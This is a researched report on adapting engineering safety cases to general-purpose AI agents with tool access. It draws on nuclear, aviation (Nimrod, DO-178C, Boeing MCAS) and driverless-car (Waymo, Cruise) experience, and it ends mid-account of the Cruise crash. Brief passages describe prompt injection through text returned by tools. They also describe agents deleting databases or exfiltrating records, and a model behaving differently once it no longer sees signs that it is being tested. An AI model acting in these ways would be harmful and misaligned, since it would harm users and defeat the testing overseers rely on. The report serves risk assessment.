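# Safety cases for releasing general-purpose AI models that can use tools

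## What a safety case is, and what tool access adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft write them, usually before a system is built or switched on, and a regulator or another reviewer judges whether the argument holds. Since 2024, AI developers and researchers have been adapting the method to general-purpose AI models, including models that can run code, browse the web, send messages and change files.

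The usual definition of a safety case comes from UK Defence Standard 00-56, which Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) quote in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. The most important part is the closing words, which require the system to be acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment" rather than in general. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the argument has to concern an outcome. A developer who reports following a design standard or running the best available tests has described a product or a process, and must still explain why serious harm is unlikely enough. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until convinced by that explanation.

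### The parts of a safety case, on a train door

*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) uses the example of a simplified controller for one door of a passenger train. The door must stay locked while the train moves, and the train must not move while the door is unlocked. The door must not hurt anyone standing in the doorway, and people must be able to open it by hand after an emergency stop. These requirements are in tension, since a permanently locked door would meet the first two but trap passengers in a fire.

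The top-level claim is the statement that the whole case aims to justify, here that the door controller is acceptably safe in service. Its context defines "in service" by specifying the train, the kind of operation and the staff. The sub-claims below it each address one dangerous event, for instance by stating that the train cannot depart with open doors. The argument is the reasoning that connects the sub-claims to the top-level claim. Here, the argument is roughly that the engineers used two standard techniques to search for dangerous events and failures, and that they have a countermeasure for everything important they found.

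One of those techniques, fault-tree analysis, works backwards from an event to the combinations of failures that could produce it. For "train departs with open doors", one such combination is a faulty optical encoder and faulty additional infrared sensors, so the engineers use more robust sensors. The other technique, failure-mode-and-effects analysis, works forwards from a single fault. It shows that the controller might miscalculate the door's position, so the engineers add a routine that detects inconsistent data and a check of the wiring during assembly. Evidence is anything that shows the engineers took these measures and that the measures work, such as design documents and test results.

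A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument may fail. Gleirscher and Carlan leave out, for simplicity, failures that share a cause, so a reviewer could object that ice or dirt might blind the encoder and the infrared sensors together, making the backup nearly useless. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats the challenged claim as unsupported until someone investigates the objection, along with everything that rests on that claim, up to the top of the argument. Investigation may refute the defeater, for example through tests on iced-up doors. If it confirms the defeater, the engineers must change the argument and possibly the train, unless the flaw is small enough for them to accept openly. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to look for defeaters in their own cases, because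 people who have built an argument for safety tend to notice what confirms it.

Engineers usually draw all this as a diagram. One notation for doing so, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. It shows claims as "goals" in rectangles, reasoning steps as "strategies" in parallelograms, and references to evidence as "solutions" in circles, with other shapes for context, assumptions and justifications. In GSN, an assumption is a statement deliberately left without support. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes an example strategy, arguing that the engineers have eliminated all hazards, with the attached assumption "All credible hazards have been identified". The standard also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

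The safety consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a plainer alternative to GSN. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, an argument node describes the approach to supporting it, and an evidence node points to a document such as a reliability report. A safety case can omit the argument node where the step is obvious. The test report on the door sensors would be a solution in GSN and evidence in CAE, but the choice of notation matters little.

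### Hazard, risk and what remains

In a safety case, "hazard", "hazardous event" and "risk" have separate meanings, though ordinary speech blurs them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper critical of how AI researchers have borrowed the method, gives the standard definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an opening in the side of a moving train. A hazardous event is one that can cause harm, such as the train pulling out with the door open. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

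Engineers try to eliminate a hazard first. Where they cannot, they make the harm less likely or less severe. The risk left after all the safeguards is called the residual risk. A person or body must be responsible for it, and either accept it or pay for more protection.

British law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An employer may decline a further safeguard only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the gain, not merely higher than it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), says operators should document the options they considered and justify the ones they discarded. It lists treating a design as ALARP because it meets the numerical targets as a common mistake, since the operator must still take any other reasonably practicable precaution.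 Tolerating the remaining risk, according to a text on nuclear risk that the regulator publishes, means living with it for the sake of some benefit while keeping it under review.

### From rulebooks to arguments

Under a prescriptive regime, the regulator lists the measures an operator must take, such as fitting a certain kind of lock or building walls to a certain thickness. Under a goal-setting regime, the regulator states the result it wants, and the operator has to argue that its own design achieves it. Kelly (2003) described a marked shift in Europe from prescriptive to goal-setting regulation. Habli and colleagues summarise the reasoning as being that developers and operators know their systems best and that fixed rules lag behind fast-changing technology. The obvious weakness is that the party making the argument has an interest in having it accepted.

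British nuclear operators adopted safety cases first, in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 requires a licence to operate a nuclear installation, and today's licences require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Other industries mostly adopted safety cases after disasters of their own. Offshore oil and gas did so after the explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations date from 1992. The railways followed after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. High-rise housing is the latest, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

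The best-known failure of the method is the loss of XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft had a safety case that had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the official Nimrod Review of 2009, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, the review's author, Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), by then a judge, said that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the whole case to the aircraft's manufacturers and that hardly anyone at the base that flew the Nimrods knew it existed. The case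 left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed XV230.

Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved already believed the aircraft was "safe anyway", since it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case became paperwork to confirm that belief. GSN can make this worse, because an author who starts with "the system is safe" at the top of the page will tend to fill in whatever supports it. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records that this was one of four recommendations, out of 84, that the government rejected.

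He still did not want to abolish safety cases, and called them invaluable when properly used. The review held that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). That seems right about the Nimrod, where an engineer could have seen the fuel, the hot pipe and the missing fire suppression. But the finding is weaker support for safety cases in general. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Buhl and colleagues add that most practitioners think they work, but that direct evidence is hard to get because the accidents are rare.

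### Models, agents and tools

A train-door controller does one job, whereas Habli and colleagues define a general-purpose model as one whose developer did not explicitly consider the final system it would be used in. The large language models behind today's chatbots are a familiar example. People use them for translation, tax questions, programming and many tasks that no developer listed.

By itself, a general-purpose AI model only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop with tools. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to find out why a nightly sales report has failed. The software passes the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request to open the error log, and the software opens the log and adds its contents to the model's input. The model then outputs a request to change a line in the script that builds the report,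 and another to run the script. The software returns the result, and the loop continues until the model produces an answer or somebody stops it. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance, because each step depends on what the previous tool returned.

The three tools in this example carry different dangers. A tool that reads, like the log viewer, changes nothing outside the model, but it can give the model private data and text from strangers. That text may contain instructions that the model then follows, which is called prompt injection. A tool that writes can make only the kind of change its designer has fixed, such as editing a file or sending an email. A tool that executes runs whatever program the model writes, so this single entry on the list of tools can do anything that the computer and the user's account permit a program to do.

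The same model makes a different system with each set of tools. If the office agent can only read, the most likely harm is a wrong diagnosis that a person can check before acting on it. If it can write, it can corrupt the sales figures. If it can execute, it could delete the database or send customer records to another machine. The model's scores on any test that its developer ran without tools are the same in all three versions. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts expanded tool access among the changes that invalidate earlier evidence. It adds that a company building on somebody else's model may not control when that model changes.

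Developers now download tools that act more than any other kind. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How are AI Agents used?*, analysed about 177,000 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to outside services. It sorted them into tools for perception, reasoning and action. Over those 16 months, the share of action tools in monthly downloads rose from 24% to 65%. General-purpose tools for unconstrained settings such as the open web reached half of all downloads, and 95% of those downloads involved the ability to act. Software work accounted for 90% of downloads. Downloads from public repositories are an imperfect measure because they exclude private tools and don't show what agents do with the tools they have.

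### Bounded function and staged testing

A conventional safety case leans on two assumptions that tool access puts under strain.

Bounded function is the assumption that people can list, before release, what a system will do and under which conditions. It allows an engineer to conclude that the system is safe after dealing with every hazard on the list. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects operators to identify hazards thoroughly and systematically and to state all the limits within which the plant may run. It also expects them normally to freeze the design before construction and to control any later change formally. Makers of driverless cars draw a comparable boundary when they state the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed the vehicle. The Nimrod safety case covered a bounded system, but its list of hazards was poor. For an agent that can execute code, it is doubtful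 that even careful developers could list the actions, though they can still list outcomes they want to prevent, or take tools away.

Researchers disagree about how far this breaks the older method. Lee and colleagues argue that the traditional logic is insufficient on its own because developers discover a model's capabilities after training, whereas aircraft engineers specify an aircraft's capabilities beforehand. They grant that older safety cases already handle probabilities, human operators and gradual drift in use. Habli and colleagues trust established practice more, provided that the case covers the whole system in its setting. They think an analyst should draw the boundary around the hospital or office that uses the model, where listing hazards looks more feasible than for the model alone.

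Staged testing means moving a system through increasingly exposed stages. It assumes that each stage limits harm and that behaviour in one stage predicts behaviour in the next. A new nuclear plant, for example, may go through "inactive" commissioning, with no nuclear material present and only ordinary industrial dangers, then "active" commissioning, and then operation. A valid safety case has to cover each stage, although the operator may write one case for several stages. The regulator expects each new stage to build on information from the one before. According to the regulator's guide, every aspect of nuclear safety should have been demonstrated by the end of active commissioning.

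The early stages thus limit the harm from mistakes and supply much of the evidence for the later cases. Engineers can test a pump this way because it responds to pressure and temperature, and they can reproduce both before the fuel arrives. AI developers can do something similar with a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from outside systems. A sandbox limits harm only while it contains those actions. Sandbox tests are useful as predictions only to the extent that the model acts the same way after release, when the tools, the data and the people giving instructions may all be different, and the model may no longer see signs in its input that it is being tested.

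## Certifying aircraft software

Airliner software comes close to the ideal of a bounded function, because its certification is based on a written list of everything the software must do. The US industry body RTCA published the main standard, DO-178C, in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues it as ED-12C. Under DO-178C, a developer shows that it has met the standard's objectives. Unlike the author of a safety case, it does not have to argue from scratch that the software is safe, and the reasoning that links the objectives to safety stays mostly unstated.

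### From a hazard to a line of code

Engineers start by listing the aircraft's functions. They consider what would happen if each one failed or acted at the wrong moment, and grade the worst result. The grades run from "catastrophic", which could mean several deaths and the loss of the aircraft, to "no effect" (Mobility Engineering, *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, 2017). The grade determines the software level, which in turn determines the objectives that must be met.

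| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate for the system, per flight hour | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No comparable figure | 26 | No coverage target |
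| E | No safety effect | None | 0 | None |

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tells developers in *AC 20-115D* (2017) to satisfy all the objectives for their software's level. The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and records. Level A has 71 objectives, and for 30 of them somebody other than the author has to do the checking.

Ground spoilers, for example, are panels that rise from the wings after landing to remove the remaining lift. One requirement might be that they deploy only if the pilot has armed them and the wheels either bear weight or are spinning. Engineers break this into more detailed software requirements and write code for each one. They derive the tests from the requirements rather than from the code, and they record every link so that a reviewer can trace a requirement to its code and tests, or a line of code back to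 its requirement.

They then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised (structural coverage). If the tests missed a line, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line does something nobody asked for. *DO-178C Guidance*, by the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, says that coverage and the tracing records together show that all the implemented functions trace back to requirements.

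For the spoilers, a single test in which they deploy would run every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B needs a second test in which they stay down. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes four tests. None of these tests would reveal a mistake in the requirement. If the spoilers should also wait for another signal that nobody thought of, the code can pass every test and still be dangerous.

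All of this depends on a finite specification that people can break into smaller pieces, but a trained model has no specification below the top level. Engineers can require a neural network to find the runway in a camera image, but they cannot write a requirement for each of its numerical weights. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the links between levels of requirements as broken, because the lower-level requirements are in effect the trained algorithm. It adds that engineers may be unable to identify the ways such a system can misbehave, which undermines the failure-mode analysis used on the train door. Structural coverage also loses its meaning, because a typical network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every input. One photograph can therefore exercise nearly all the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network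 will handle the next. A general-purpose model lacks even the top-level requirement, because its developer has not listed the tasks it will perform.

### How much testing can prove

A developer who cannot trace behaviour to requirements might hope to make up for it with a long run of successful tests. Suppose that each trial has the same probability *p* of failure and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

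(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can claim a failure rate of at most about one in 1,000. One failure in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

The bound holds only if the trials resemble a random sample of real use. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make this a condition of any prediction from test data. They point out that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody then knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

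For a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the 3/*n* rule requires three billion hours without one. Flying day and night, one aircraft would need about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would need about 342 years. The target is still not absurd, because Littlewood and Strigini calculate that it leaves roughly a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

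Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In their example, successive fixes had cut an experimental program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to under 0.001. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If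 the versions failed independently, their small failure probabilities would multiply together, but when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than independence predicts. Even a test with no coincident failures wouldn't rule out rarer ones, since a shared failure that occurs once in ten million hours would probably not appear in 100 years of testing.

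Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same limit by asking what an observer should believe after the test. If an observer with no prior opinion watches a system run for some period without failure, they should give even odds that it will run as long again without failing. To give even odds of a billion failure-free hours, that observer would have to watch the system run for a billion hours. Someone who wants to claim a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must have believed the system was that reliable before the test began.

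A development method's good record is only limited evidence that its next product will be ultra-reliable. If a method has produced ten ultra-reliable products out of ten, then by the same reasoning the eleventh has an 11 in 12 chance of success, assuming it resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining test results with a good process record gives more confidence than either alone, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

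DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software failure rates from development data because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the passage explaining this. The one-in-a-billion figure for airliners excludes software faults, so software receives an assurance level but no measured failure rate. Confidence in the software comes from its requirements, a disciplined development process and, later, millions of hours in service.

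Testing is more feasible when the reliability target is modest, or when the system acts rarely and can be tested quickly. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that receives one input a day could reach their target in 1.32 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. The developer of an office agent could support a claim of at most one serious failure in 10,000 tasks with 30,000 sandbox runs without a serious failure, which is practical. Getting 30,000 tasks that resemble what users will ask for is much harder. The same arithmetic applies to mileage testing of cars.

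### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Testing cannot establish the lowest failure rates, so certification depends heavily on the original hazard grades. Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a grade is wrong. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when the nose was high. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

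Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests in 2016 revealed a handling problem at low speed as well, so Boeing dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act repeatedly, starting again five seconds after the pilots trimmed the nose back up if the sensor reading was still high.

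Boeing had graded an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" and kept that grade after the enlargement. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the simulator tests behind the grade moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement, so the pilots never faced the other warnings that the fault would set off. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012 and found the result catastrophic.

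Because a failure of MCAS was graded "major", Boeing could let the system rely on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. The highest grade, "catastrophic", would have ruled this design out, because US rules do not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) concluded that the single-sensor design had met the certification requirements because of incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond.

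The regulator had little chance to correct the mistake. The US Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) reported that Boeing did not submit certification documents detailing the enlargement. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that the documents Boeing submitted did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

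On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157. The FAA grounded the fleet for 20 months before approving a version of MCAS that compares both sensors, acts once per event and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the control column.

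MCAS was a tightly bounded function that could have been described in a page or two. Tracing and coverage could not have caught the error because the code met its requirement, which was to move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees based on one sensor's reading. They should have caught a different error in the software for an alert that the two sensors disagreed, which worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, contrary to its specification. Staged testing partly worked, since flight tests exposed the low-speed problem, but Boeing fixed that problem by changing the function and kept the old hazard grade. A developer makes the same kind of change by letting an office agent write files based on tests in which it could only read them.

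### Machine learning in the cockpit

Aviation regulators have tried to keep machine learning within limits. The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A developer can assess a learned system before use and must reassess every updated version. The FAA treats learning systems as a research topic, because nobody can check each version in advance. It expects its existing rules on aircraft systems to be adequate for learned AI, but not the detailed guidance on tracing software. It works out methods with companies project by project, and wants them to start with small drones, experimental aircraft and functions whose failure would have minor effects.

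The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the missing guidance together, as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not adapt afterwards. The draft defines the machine-learning part of an aircraft system as a "defined and bounded" set of models with their data processing. Developers cannot use it for anything above level C, and it leaves out information security and human factors. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The two bodies had hoped to publish in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's AI working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

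The cap at level C keeps these models out of functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft, but only if someone has classified the severity of the failure correctly. Level C covers "major" failures. Boeing put unintended MCAS activation in that category, and it later contributed to two fatal crashes.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along with formal rules. Its November 2025 proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal includes supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI and other techniques for later. By September 2026, comments had closed but EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general framework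 to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, and to operations with no human present. The draft is exploratory and does not authorize either one.

Whatever the technique, EASA wants evidence that a system works within a declared operational domain. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what task the system supports, what the limits of its domain are and what it should not be used for. The maker of a runway detector can answer all three questions, but the provider of a general-purpose agent would struggle to, even if the agent's weights never changed after release, because its behaviour would still vary with its instructions, its tools and whatever it read. Freezing the model therefore meets only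 part of what aviation regulators ask for.

The same EASA paper does allow engineers to use AI tools in their own work. It says a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the developer has to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A general-purpose model could therefore draft code for a flight computer, provided that engineers then put the code through the same tracing and tests as any other.

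## Safety cases for driverless cars

Like flight software, a driverless car does one job, but nobody can list everything it will meet on the road. Developers compensate by restricting where and when it drives, releasing it in stages and monitoring it after release. This approach has failed in two different ways in California. Cruise lost its permits three weeks after a single crash in 2023. Waymo, whose published crash rates are far below those of human drivers, lost access to the state's freeways in November 2026.

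### Three standards

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a bug in the braking software. Engineers list the hazardous events a malfunction could cause and rate each on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries the victim may not survive). Exposure, from E0 to E4, reflects how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, reflects how easily the driver or somebody else could still avoid the harm, and a C3 rating means that fewer than nine in ten people would avoid it.

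The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, and a higher level demands more rigorous design and testing. When all three ratings are at least 1, the standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding them up. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while a lower total requires only ordinary quality management. Steering that locks at highway speed would probably score S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10, or level D. A reversing camera that freezes might score S1, E4 and C2, because drivers reverse on most trips but can usually look round. Those ratings add up to 7, or level A.

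A driverless car has no driver to look round if the camera fails. Other road users may still get out of the way, but a cautious engineer would rate the fault C3 for controllability, which raises it to level B. Boeing also relied on controllability when it graded MCAS, assuming that pilots would respond correctly and in time.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough. For example, a working camera may fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, and uses the term triggering condition for whatever exposes it, such as low sun or a wet road. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers deal with the known hazardous scenarios by improving the car or restricting its use. They then test widely to find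 unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, though they can never show that they have found them all.

UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a vehicle with no human driver. It lists many topics that the developer must either address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for any test. It also ties the safety case to road data through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold attached to a particular claim. For the claim that a car stops for school buses, the indicator might be illegal passes per million miles. If the rate exceeds the threshold, the developer has found a defeater, even if nobody has been hurt.

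The school-bus example is real. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after robotaxis passed buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The remedy was a software update that Waymo had finished installing in November. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. A developer therefore needs to track the claim that a fix has worked as closely as the original claim.

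### The operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle's developers designed it to drive. The usual definition, from the engineering body SAE International, includes geography, the environment, the time of day and features of the road and traffic. One domain might be the surface streets of a single city, at any hour, in any weather except snow. The developer has to show that the car drives safely in those conditions, can detect when they no longer hold, and can then bring itself to a safe state.

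Limiting a car to a defined operating domain removes whole categories of hazards from the safety case. A company that operates only in warm cities does not need to show that its cars can brake safely on packed snow. The domain also gives regulators a limit they can enforce, since an inspector can check whether a car was on a permitted road far more easily than whether its software is safe.

A developer cannot list in advance the events that will occur inside the domain. A street that met every condition in the morning may be flooded by evening, or its traffic lights may be out. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets, and CBS News also reports that its cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. A developer can exclude floods from the domain, but the exclusion protects people only if the car recognises a flood.

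### From simulator to freeway

Developers usually begin in simulation, where a mistake injures nobody and engineers can replay a near miss thousands of times with small changes. However, simulated pedestrians do only what somebody programmed or recorded. Developers then test real sensors and brakes on a closed track, with dummies in place of people. Next, the car goes onto public roads with a trained safety driver, who restores the controllability that ISO 26262 relies on. When the company judges the results good enough, it removes the driver in a small area and later adds streets, riders and cities.

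Waymo described several of these steps on its blog in the summer of 2026. In Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, it was about to remove the specialist from behind the wheel, with employees as the only passengers at first. In Houston and Dallas, it began carrying people from a waiting list in February and opened the service to everyone in August. It was also testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board, although its software already drove other vehicles alone. Sensor placement and braking can differ between vehicles, so Waymo did not assume that the earlier results carried over.

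Freeways have been harder for Waymo. It began driverless service on California freeways in November 2025, according to the timeline in Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It paused freeway service in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June to correct the software, and resumed freeway service in July. In August it expanded its service area in the state. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

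On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets but kept testing with specialists at the wheel.

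The encounters on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so staged release limited the harm. It was less useful for prediction, because months of testing and a recall had not shown how the cars would behave at the next set of roadworks. The DMV responded by shrinking the operational design domain, which left the city service running.

### Counting miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. It treats each mile as a trial and a death as a failure, so the 3/*n* bound from aircraft software applies. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, when Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To claim a rate no higher than that with 95% confidence, a developer needs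 about 275 million miles without a death (3/0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the easiest claim about deaths to support, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which the fleet would record about 96 deaths. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so showing that a car matches the human rate of reported injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety against fatal crashes by test-driving before release, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever else they did.

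Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
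|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The percentages imply that over these miles the cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. That category doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. If nobody died, the 3/*n* bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate. A single death would raise it to about 1.75. The record is therefore still too short to show whether the cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, although the figures for injuries are very strong.

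Waymo also makes the comparison more carefully than it could with a national average. It weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, and corrects the human injury count for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Location matters because the human injury benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

But Waymo did the analysis itself, although it used public crash reports and published methods. The analysis covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways. It also pools miles from successive software releases, and a good average over old versions does not prove that the newest one is safe. Counting injuries would not have revealed the construction-zone problem on Route 101, because nobody was hurt there.

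Waymo says that it uses its safety case to judge whether a new configuration is safe enough to release, and uses these crash figures afterwards to check that judgement.

### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, next to a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off. A pedestrian walked against the signal into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

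Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, reconstructed the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one on the technical causes. The robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. The software also calculated paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it had no step that checked for collisions between two other road users. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently.

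She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car then stopped.

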